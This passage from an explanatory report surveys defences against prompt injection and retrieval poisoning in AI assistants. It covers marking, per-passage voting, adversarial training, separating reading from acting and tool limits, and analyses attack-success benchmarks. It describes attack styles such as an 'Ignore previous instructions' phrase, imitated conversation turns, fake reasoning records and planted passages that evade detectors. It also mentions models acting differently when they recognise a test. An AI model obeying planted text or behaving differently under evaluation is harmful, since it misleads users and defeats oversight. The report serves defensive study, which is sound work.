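Once the text is in the prompt, the developer can at least label it. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts markers around the retrieved text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Sandwiching repeats the user's question after the retrieved text. Both add a few words to each prompt and work with any model.

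Phan and colleagues included both in their tests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B followed the planted instruction in short texts.

| Style of planted instruction | No defence | Text marked as data | Question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 37% | 25% | 16% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 77% | 40% | 23% |
| Imitation of a new turn in the conversation | 97% | 97% | 16% |
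| Gradual change of subject | 98% | 97% | 80% |

Marking helped against crude commands and did almost nothing against the two more sophisticated styles. This fits what Zverev and colleagues found about ordinary models, which can only infer from words and markers which text to obey. The marker is itself text, so the planted text can imitate or contradict it.

Repeating the question worked better but interfered with agents. In a test of harmful tool calls, it cut the success rate of attacks on the same model from 97 to 12 per cent. It also cut the share of agent steps that were well formed, and therefore usable, from 99 to 78 per cent.

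Marking retrieved text as untrusted adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out. But the model can't tell from the label whether a review's claim about refunds is true.

### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary prompt, one planted passage can discredit all the others, as CorruptRAG's does. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, without seeing the rest. RobustRAG then combines the answers so as to limit how much any one passage can contribute.

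The simplest defence is a majority vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves five passages, and every genuine one gives 60 days. If an attacker plants one review that gives 180 days, and it takes the place of a genuine passage, the vote is four to one for 60 days. The review counts as only one vote, whatever the attacker writes in it. If the attacker plants three such reviews, the vote is three to two for 180 days.

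The general condition is

v₁ − v₂ > m

where m is the number of planted passages, and v₁ and v₂ are the numbers of votes for the most popular and second most popular answers among the genuine passages that remain. With one planted passage, 4 − 0 is greater than 1, so the right answer is certain to win. With three, 2 − 0 is less than 3, and the guarantee is gone.

The guarantee can also fail with a single planted passage. Suppose two of the four genuine passages give a refund period of 60 days, an old blog post gives 30, and the page on payment cards gives none, so the model abstains on that page. The lead is 2 − 1 = 1, which is not greater than 1, and an attacker can create a tie by planting a review giving 30 days. An outdated page therefore makes the attack easier, and an index with many outdated pages lets an attacker choose among false answers that already have support.

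Voting doesn't work for free text, because "60 days" and "about two months" would count as different answers. RobustRAG instead collects the keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them alone. In the tests with short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least 20 per cent of the answers other than "I don't know", with the requirement capped at three answers. When all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two, so one planted passage can't introduce a new word. When five or fewer do, a keyword needs to appear in only one, so a planted word can get through, although the right one may get through too.

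Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions about recent news, using Mistral-7B and ten passages. Without an attack, it answered 71 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary system. For 38 per cent of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage. The ordinary system has no such guarantee for any question. With multiple-choice questions, which allow a plain vote, the provable share was 71 per cent.

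The loss of accuracy is greater for questions that require facts from several documents, because none of the separate answers contains all of them. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares RobustRAG with two later methods, TrustRAG and the paper's own. TrustRAG groups the retrieved documents by similarity, removes clusters that look like copies of one planted text, and compares what remains with the model's own knowledge. The ShieldRAG method first drops documents whose word overlap with the question is unusually low or high. It gets a candidate answer from each remaining document, then runs a new search for each candidate, excluding the documents that produced the candidates. The model then discards unsupported claims and bases its answer on the new evidence and its own knowledge.

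The table shows the drawbacks of these methods with Llama-3.1-8B when there was no attack. Each question set had 100 questions. HotpotQA is the set whose questions combine facts.

| Method | Model calls per question | Running time | Correct, HotpotQA | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | not reported | not reported | 56% | 81% | 82% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 1 | 1× | 55% | 79% | 89% |
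| RobustRAG | 11 | 3.4× | 43% | 56% | 76% |
| TrustRAG | 3 | 1.9–2.0× | 57% | 76% | 86% |
| ShieldRAG | 9 | 4.6–4.9× | 63% | 87% | 90% |

RobustRAG made the most model calls but wasn't the slowest, because each call contains only one short passage. On HotpotQA, it reduced accuracy with GPT-4o from 81 to 43 per cent, a larger drop than with Llama.

ShieldRAG looks like the best of these defences if the operator can accept the delay. With five planted documents per question, written using a mix of three attack methods, it reduced the attacker's success rate on the three datasets from 64–88 per cent to 5–14 per cent. In a separate run on HotpotQA, an attacker who knew the filter's thresholds and rewrote the documents to fit them raised the success rate from 20 to 27 per cent.

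But under that attack ShieldRAG did only about as well as the model did with no documents at all (the first row of the table), answering 57, 77 and 80 per cent of the questions correctly. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the model gave the right number of seasons of a television series from memory, although the documents didn't support it. The shop's assistant can't answer questions about the refund period from memory, so these results probably overstate how much ShieldRAG or TrustRAG would help it.

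### Training the model

Model developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI built for this training. GPT-Red tried to make other models follow text planted in files, web pages, emails and tool outputs. It earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defending models earned one when they resisted and still finished their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

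By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in a copy of a published attack set, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, and on several tests of indirect injection in developer tools and browsing, it resisted more than 97 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities and no increase in needless refusals, so users lose very little from this defence. The developer, however, needs a lot of computing power for the training. GPT-Red alone used as much as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

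The 0.05 per cent figure measures resistance to the attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against, and a different attacker may do better. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that uses a fake record of the model's own reasoning. It worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and still works up to 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic took a similar approach to protect Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, when it controls a web browser. During training, it rewarded the model for refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages. It also added classifiers that scan all untrusted content and change the model's behaviour when they detect an attack. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that about 1 per cent of attacks succeeded when an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic considers this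 a meaningful risk and says prompt injection is "far from a solved problem".

This training teaches a model to resist commands, so these figures say little about corpus poisoning.

### Separating reading from acting

In all the defences described so far, one model both reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that gives these jobs to separate models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a policy before every tool call.

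Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to find out which size reviewers recommend and email her the answer. The plan is to read the reviews, extract a size and send it to the address on her account. If a review contains an instruction to send her purchase history to another address, it may influence the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value for the size and can't add a step to the plan. If a task took an address from a review, the interpreter would have a record of where the address came from and could block the email.

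This control of where data may go is called information-flow control. Its drawbacks are moderate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it guards against succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and a developer has to rebuild the agent around it. It also works badly for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because nobody can write the plan before reading the email.

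The protection has gaps even in principle. CaMeL's designers found side channels, where information leaks indirectly, for example through whether a certain step runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a subset of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. The labels can also be wrong from the start. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the system labels it as the user's own.

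*Cordon-MAS*, by Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), applies information-flow control to answers instead of actions. One model reads the documents and reduces each to short claims, such as "refund period: 180 days". An auditor compares the claims, a gate decides whether enough evidence remains, and a last model writes the answer without ever seeing the documents. The auditor gives each claim a risk score

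R = I · (1 − S)

where I is how much the answer changes if the claim is removed, and S is the share of claims on the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects claims with a score above 0.65.

In the shop, a planted claim of 180 days might have an influence of 0.8 and no support, so it scores 0.8 and the auditor rejects it. If half the other claims agree with the genuine 60-day rule, that rule scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and passes. But a rule often appears on only one official page. The genuine claim then has no support either and also scores 0.8, so the auditor would reject both claims and the assistant would refuse to answer.

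With Cordon-MAS, the share of attacked questions on which the system endorsed the false claim fell from 27.5 to 2.1 per cent across five sets of 50 questions each. The main drawback was that it refused many questions, answering only 60 per cent when there was no attack. The answers it did give were right more often than an ordinary system's, so it still answered 49 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 53 per cent for the ordinary system. Each question took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

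Yu, Xing and colleagues also tested an alternative that is cheaper to run, in which one model reads everything and checks for contradictions before answering. This reduced endorsement of false claims only from 34 to 24 per cent. The model often noted the contradiction in its reasoning but then repeated the false claim, which is a good argument for the separation. However, the separation can't help when an attacker plants several documents that support one another, because their agreement looks like independent evidence, and 63 per cent of such attacks got through.

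### Least privilege and confirmation

A developer can restrict an agent's tools without rebuilding the agent. Progent, for example, enforces the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. It checks each tool call against fixed rules and can run in front of an existing agent without changes to it. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

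The shop's assistant might be allowed to look up only the logged-in customer's orders and to refund at most $100 without involving a member of staff. OpenAI compares these limits to those placed on a human customer service agent. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so other systems cap the refunds the agent can give.

A badly chosen limit protects very little. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office, and GPT-Red got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the rules allowed. It also got the machine to cancel another customer's order. A rule that customers can cancel only their own orders would have prevented the cancellation, regardless of the model's output.

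For actions that are sometimes right and sometimes harmful, the software can ask the user first. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a mechanism called Safe Url either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Confirming takes time and attention, and if the requests come often, people will presumably approve them without reading. It is safer for ordinary software, rather than the model, to write the request, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe a theft as a routine update.

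None of these limits would correct a false refund period. When the assistant tells a customer that she has 180 days, it makes no unusual tool call, sends no private data and is always permitted to answer her. Narisetty and colleagues describe a harmful statement as a failure of content and a harmful action as a failure of authorisation, and the rules around the model govern only actions. Even CaMeL would let the quarantined model return "180 days" as the answer.

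False facts can also lead to harmful actions within the limits. If the assistant relies on the review, it may approve an $80 refund on day 150, and the cap won't stop it. It is safer for the refund tool to take the refund period and the delivery date from the shop's database. The operator could add a similar rule for answers, so that only official pages can supply a refund period. But that rule is another form of the source control at the start of the pipeline, and it is only as reliable as the labels on the documents.

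### Rare attacks or limited damage

People who work on these defences disagree about which to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic put much of their effort into training and layers of checks, and their figures have improved quickly. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, and expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person could. Combining layers can stop more attacks than using one, even when each layer misses some. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, combined a screen for users' messages, a rule that retrieved text can't override the operator's instructions, and a check on the output. On three older models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent for the best single layer. The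 median delay was only 61 milliseconds, but the system flagged about one harmless message in 20.

The opposing view is that a low rate gives no assurance against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.05 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation can overestimate the risk. In coding tasks, 4.7 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at the first attempt. The same calculation predicts 99 per cent after 100 attempts, but Narisetty and colleagues quote a measured figure of 63 per cent.

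They also cite the history of SQL injection, which programmers ended by keeping commands and data apart rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Natural language has no grammar that would allow this separation inside a model, so it has to be enforced outside the model. Willison has welcomed designs of this kind, including those in a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which give up generality for protection by deliberately preventing agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

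The argument for structural defences is convincing for limiting actions. A rule that caps refunds from the tool at $100 holds however many times an attacker tries to break it. The argument is weaker for whole systems, because someone has to write the right rules and label the sources correctly, and most published results come from fixed sets of attacks. Structural defences also do little to prevent false answers, so for those the shop has to rely on controlling its sources and on methods that only make errors less likely.

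In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. OpenAI recommends designing agents so that a successful manipulation does limited damage, and Narisetty and colleagues accept that training and filters are useful as one layer of defence. How much an operator should rely on a low failure rate depends on the worst thing the system is allowed to do. One successful attack in 2,000 attempts may be tolerable for an assistant that can only answer questions and look up the customer's own order. If an agent can pay any supplier from the company's account, the first successful attack could cost the company more than the agent's time savings are worth.

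## How far can measurements of security be trusted?

Operators who rely on a low failure rate need to know how it was measured. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves the goal. This rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more often than human testers did.

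### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes one of the few tests that use the same attacks on models from several developers. The security company Gray Swan built the test with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Contestants looked for texts that would make an AI agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The 28 scenarios covered coding, tool use and controlling a computer screen. After removing duplicates, the testers selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

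Each attempt in this test is one attack from that list. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding on the first attempt and within 15 attempts. The last column shows what the chance within 15 attempts would be if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
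| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The most resistant model from another developer was Muse Spark, at 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did worse than Sol, at 30.4 and 43.9 per cent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. On prompt injection, the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), states only that the model is more resistant than Opus 5, so a customer who read only the announcement would miss the exception.

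### What repeated attempts show

With a 0.2 per cent chance per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0 per cent

The measured figure is 2.0 per cent. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a true rate of 0.15 per cent would give 2.2 per cent. The attempts are therefore not independent, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

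Suppose Opus 5 were vulnerable in only one of the 28 scenarios. For the average success rate to be 0.2 per cent, attacks in that scenario would have to succeed 5.6 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would then be 58 per cent in that scenario and zero in the others. This averages to 2.1 per cent over all 28, which is close to the measured figure, although many other patterns would also fit.

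In general, if pᵢ is the success rate in scenario i, p̄ the average of these rates, n the number of scenarios and k the number of attempts, then

(1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

The two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally vulnerable or k is 1. An operator therefore can't tell from a low average whether a model is slightly weak everywhere or very weak in one place.

Two of Anthropic's other tests show how far the success rate in one scenario can be from the average. In both, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at Opus 5 in each scenario, and the model reasoned at length before acting. The attacker succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts in coding tasks and 0.54 per cent in tasks where the model controlled a computer screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. All the computer-use successes (about 15) came from one of 14 scenarios, so the success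 rate in that scenario was about 7.5 per cent. An operator whose product resembled it would face 14 times the average risk.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5, described earlier, follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports a success rate of 33.6 per cent within ten attempts, not far below the 38 per cent expected if attempts were independent. The gap becomes wide only by the 100th attempt, when the attacker has presumably broken most of the easy scenarios and is left with the hard ones.

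### A small rate over many documents

An attack success rate of 0.2 per cent can still be too high for an agent that reads a lot of outside text. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails and reviews a month, and one in 100 contains an attack as effective as those in the benchmark. The agent would face 1,200 attacks a year, of which 2.4 would succeed on average. If the attacks' outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 18 per cent in a month and 91 per cent in a year.

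If the attacks are not independent, the last two figures change but the average remains 2.4. If all 1,200 emails were copies of one text, most years might pass without a successful attack, while in a bad year hundreds of copies could succeed. An operator who expects occasional single failures would be badly prepared for such a year.

One attack in 100 documents is probably far too high an estimate for most businesses, since Google's scan of the web found mostly pranks and little sophistication. At one in 10,000, the same agent would meet 12 attacks a year, and the chance of at least one success would be 2.4 per cent. So the risk depends heavily on how many serious attacks the agent meets, which no benchmark can measure.

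### Coding, computer use and browsing

The same model can resist attacks well in one kind of task and badly in another. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in three of Anthropic's tests, with the models reasoning at length. "Protected" means additional safeguards were on.

| Model | Coding | Coding, protected | Computer use | Computer use, protected | Browser | Browser, protected |
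|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 2.09 | 7.14 | 5.11 | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 29.7 | 0 |

No model is the most resistant in every column. The largest surprise is Claude Mythos 5, which did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 within 15 attempts 2.6 per cent of the time. In the browser without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Anyone who had chosen Mythos 5 for a browser agent because of its benchmark result would have chosen badly, unless they also used the safeguards.

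The tests in the three columns differed in difficulty and in the safeguards they used. In the browser test, professional testers wrote the attacks and had 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios, compared with 200 per scenario in the other two tests. In coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a setting called auto mode combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

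If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the zeros in the last column would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with successful attacks in up to 2.3 per cent of situations. The zeros are also results for the whole product, not for the model alone. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 is nearly immune to prompt injection, but limited that claim to Anthropic's own software. If the shop built its own browser agent on Opus 5, it would start from a success rate for attacks closer to the 3.7 per cent and would have to provide equivalent safeguards itself.

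Anthropic does not report a false-alarm rate with these results. A classifier that blocked every action would also score zero, so an operator needs to know how often auto mode stops harmless work. Small differences can also be due to chance. For example, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 40 coding scenarios against Mythos 5 with the probes on, up from 8 without them, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly.

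### Comparing developers

Even the Gray Swan results don't compare developers on fully equal terms. Anthropic ran the test itself, using its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. That difference should favour the other developers, so it can't explain Opus 5's lead. The choice of attacks might explain part of it, because an attack is more likely to work on the models it was developed against. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of these models, and Anthropic warns that its score is therefore not directly comparable.

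Two scores on this benchmark give a rough idea of how large a difference must be to matter. Claude Fable 5 scored 2.8 per cent within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder, and Mythos 5 scored 2.6. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as in earlier versions, so a gap of a few tenths of a point means little. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

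Comparing each developer's own figures is much harder. The published attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol run from 0.05 per cent for GPT-Red's direct injections, in OpenAI's test, to 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Both can be correct, because the tests used different attackers and allowed different numbers of attempts. Opus 5 did far better than Sol on the one test that both models took, but a buyer who compared OpenAI's 0.05 per cent for Sol with Anthropic's 3.7 per cent for Opus 5 in the browser would conclude that Sol was safer.

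Readers also cannot simply compare one developer's figures over time. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with its old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with new ones. For the later Opus 4.8 alone, the rate in the table above is 31.5 per cent. The newer model may have been weaker, but the test had also changed, with professional testers replacing an automated attacker. Similarly, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in February 2026, whereas 7 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the coding test published in July.

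Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's general audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers examined the model's internal states as well as its output, and found signs in 43 per cent of the test conversations that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. The audit didn't specifically concern prompt injection, but the same doubt applies, because a planted instruction may be easier to refuse in an obviously artificial mailbox than in a real one.

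### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks, such as the Gray Swan benchmark, is easy to repeat and gives every model the same test. But a model can become good at resisting familiar attacks and remain open to new ones. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores were too close to distinguish them.

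An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic cites, showed that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection. MINE and ShieldRAG, described earlier, still helped against adaptive attackers, but less than their first results suggested.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and still in 57.1 per cent with them.

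"Adaptive" attacks also differ in what they were adapted to. The automated attacker in the tests of Opus 5, a Gray Swan tool called Shade, improves its attacks through search, trial and error, and human advice. For the computer-use test, it optimised them directly against the test cases. For the coding test, it optimised them against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then ran it on the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, part of the improvement from 7.03 to 0.56 per cent arises because the attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.8 and not against Opus 5. The coding figures for new models are therefore probably lower than an attacker who targeted those models would achieve.

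In other respects, adaptive tests exaggerate the danger. Shade could practise on the same scenarios it was tested on, and it had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually can't see the system, and someone may notice repeated failures. These obstacles protect an email assistant better than a public chatbot, which an attacker can question repeatedly before posting a review that contains the attack.

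### Four answers to each question

The developers' tests cover only planted instructions. The usual measure of a defence against corpus poisoning is how many of the attacker's answers it prevents. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) shows that this measure can make a defence look useful even when the total number of the attacker's answers hasn't changed.

They obtained four answers to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence, and kept everything else the same. The experiment used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, with five passages in each prompt and Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model. An answer counted against the defence if it contained the attacker's chosen answer anywhere in its text, a method known as string matching. Here are the counts for the defence TrustRAG on HotpotQA:

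| Documents | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| No planted passages | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage per question | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of the 60 affected responses but introduced it into 20 that hadn't contained it, so the total stayed at 60. The usual way of reporting results would count only the removals and conclude that TrustRAG blocked a third of the successful attacks. A second defence, adapted from RobustRAG's keyword method, removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others.

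Dahal and Xiong express this with two differences. N is the number of attacker's answers prevented minus the number introduced, here 20 − 20 = 0. H is the increase when nobody has planted anything, here 29 − 17 = 12. Their sum measures how much the defence reduces the effect of the attack:

N + H = (60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 12

With TrustRAG, the attack adds 31 of the attacker's answers instead of 43, but only because TrustRAG made the attacker's answer more common even without an attack. The answer was no less common under attack. An evaluation that published only the number of answers added would therefore misleadingly suggest an improvement.

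The sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for N runs from −12 to 13, so TrustRAG may have made things moderately better or worse. With five planted passages per question, it clearly helped. It prevented 65 of the attacker's answers and introduced one, reducing the total from 96 to 32.

### Mentioning and endorsing

String matching has a serious fault, because it can count a correct reply as a successful attack. If the shop's assistant replies, "A review gives 180 days, but the returns page gives 60", it has handled the attack correctly, but string matching still counts a success for the attacker because the reply contains the attacker's figure of 180 days.

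Dahal and Xiong therefore read all 40 pairs of responses that had changed. Of the 20 apparent preventions, 16 were real, but only 6 of the 20 apparent introductions were, so the true balance favoured TrustRAG. In the other 14 apparent introductions, TrustRAG's response mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

They also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. Endorsements on HotpotQA fell from 35 without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG. The verdict was uncertain for 9 responses without a defence and 10 with TrustRAG, but counting all of those as endorsements still gives a fall from 44 to 21.

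On Natural Questions, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of the two defences. With one planted passage per question, string matching found the attacker's answer in 46 of TrustRAG's responses and 42 of the keyword method's. The judge scored the same responses and found that 7 of TrustRAG's and 20 of the keyword method's endorsed that answer.

A third defence told the model to be careful about unreliable evidence, but endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The cause is unclear, but the result is a good reason to test even harmless-looking sentences in a template.

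The judge often gave no definite verdict. In a check of 95 responses, it gave definite verdicts on endorsement for 69, and people agreed with 64 of them. It rated the other 26 uncertain. Its results also don't establish whether TrustRAG keeps answers useful. On 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions with no planted passages, it gave no definite verdict on whether the answer was right in 147 cases with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without a defence. Some of the fall in endorsements may therefore come from vaguer answers. A vague answer about the refund period doesn't deceive a customer, but it leaves her unsure when to send the jacket back.

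### A detector that failed with more passages

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that decline to answer if the retrieval scores of the five passages show an unusual pattern. One detector measures the gap between scores, and another measures how widely the scores are spread. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 1 per cent of ordinary questions would trigger a false alarm.

With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each of these two detectors caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five, neither caught any of the 96 such responses. The attacker could evade both detectors by planting more text, without knowing that they existed. The detectors probably failed because five planted passages can fill the prompt and resemble one another, whereas a single one stands out from four genuine passages.

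The results were similar on Natural Questions, where the detectors caught 32 and 36 of 64 cases at first and then one of 92. The gap detector also failed when Mistral-7B replaced Llama. On HotpotQA, it caught 78 of 80 cases at first and then none of 100.

In all 96 HotpotQA cases, one of the five planted passages was enough to produce the attacker's answer, but adding the other four defeated the detector. A test with a single planted passage would have made the detector look almost perfect.

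The researchers also looked for a subtler attack, in which a planted passage works only together with a genuine one. In the shop, a planted review might state that all jackets now count as sale items, and the genuine returns page would supply the 14-day limit for sale items. A filter that looked for false refund periods would find none in the review. Such attacks were rare. Of 311 attempts on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, 27 produced the attacker's answer, but only 7 of these needed both passages, and none did with a 70-billion-parameter model.

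### What a security report should contain

Suppose the shop wants to test a filter against reviews that give a false refund period of 180 days. Following Dahal and Xiong's design, it runs 200 refund questions under all four conditions and has people classify the answers. These are invented results:

| Answer | No attack, filter off | No attack, filter on | Attack, filter off | Attack, filter on |
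|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 188 | 176 | 120 | 165 |
| Endorses 180 days | 0 | 0 | 70 | 12 |
| Declines to answer | 4 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong in another way | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The attack success rate alone shows only that the filter cut successful attacks from 35 to 6 per cent. The full table also shows that, with the filter, the assistant gave 12 fewer correct answers when nobody was attacking, mainly because it declined more often. The shop should also compare the answers question by question. If the filter prevented 62 of the 70 false answers but introduced 4 new ones, someone should read those 4, because they may reveal a fault that is easy to fix.

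A report of a security test has to describe the attacker, including what the attacker knew about the filter, how many attempts were allowed and whether later attempts could build on earlier ones. For planted documents, it should give results for several different numbers of documents, since one and five passages produced opposite results for Dahal and Xiong's detectors. Planted instructions need a separate test from false claims, in which success means a completed action, such as an unauthorised refund.

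Results for each scenario are more useful than an average, and counts are more useful than percentages alone, because "0 of 20" and "0 of 2,000" are both zero per cent. It also helps to record separately how often the planted text reached the prompt and how often it then changed the answer. Otherwise a filter may seem to have stopped attacks that the retriever never delivered.

Finally, the report should identify what the shop tested, including the model version, the template, the safeguards and the snapshot of the index. A result from May might not hold in June, even if no attacker has done anything new. For example, if the shop deletes an old help page about refunds, a planted review that used to rank sixth can move into the top five.

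## What does a gain in freshness, testability or security cost the other two?

Freshness, testability and security all depend on which text can reach the prompt and when, so improving one often weakens the others. For example, when the shop deletes an outdated help page, its answers become more current, but a planted review may take the page's place in the prompt, and last month's test results no longer apply.

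### Four designs compared

| Design | How old the copy can be | Repeating a test | Who can write into the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | As old as the developer's last edit | Easy, since the prompt stays the same | Developers |
| Reviewed snapshot | Time since the last release, plus the review | Easy while the operator keeps the snapshot | Authors whose documents pass the review |
| Regularly refreshed index | One refresh interval, plus any hold | Possible only on saved snapshots | Anyone who can write to an indexed source |
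| Live web search | Seconds to days, depending on the provider | Possible only on saved search results | Anyone who can publish a page that the search finds |

The more controlled designs work better for the refund period. The shop decides when its rule changes, so it can prepare a new fixed prompt or a reviewed snapshot in May and switch to it on 1 June. Live search would add little benefit and could return an old page.

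Suppose a customer who wants to return her jacket by post asks whether a postal strike is over, an hour after the union called it off. Neither a fixed prompt nor last week's snapshot will contain the answer, so the best either design can do is refer her to the postal service. An index that copies the postal service's status page every hour may have the news, but only because someone expected the question. Of the four designs, only live search can answer news questions that nobody planned for.

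A retrieval system is easy to deceive in the first hours after an event, because few reliable pages exist and planted text does best when the genuine documents match a question poorly. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

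### Live search and stored copies

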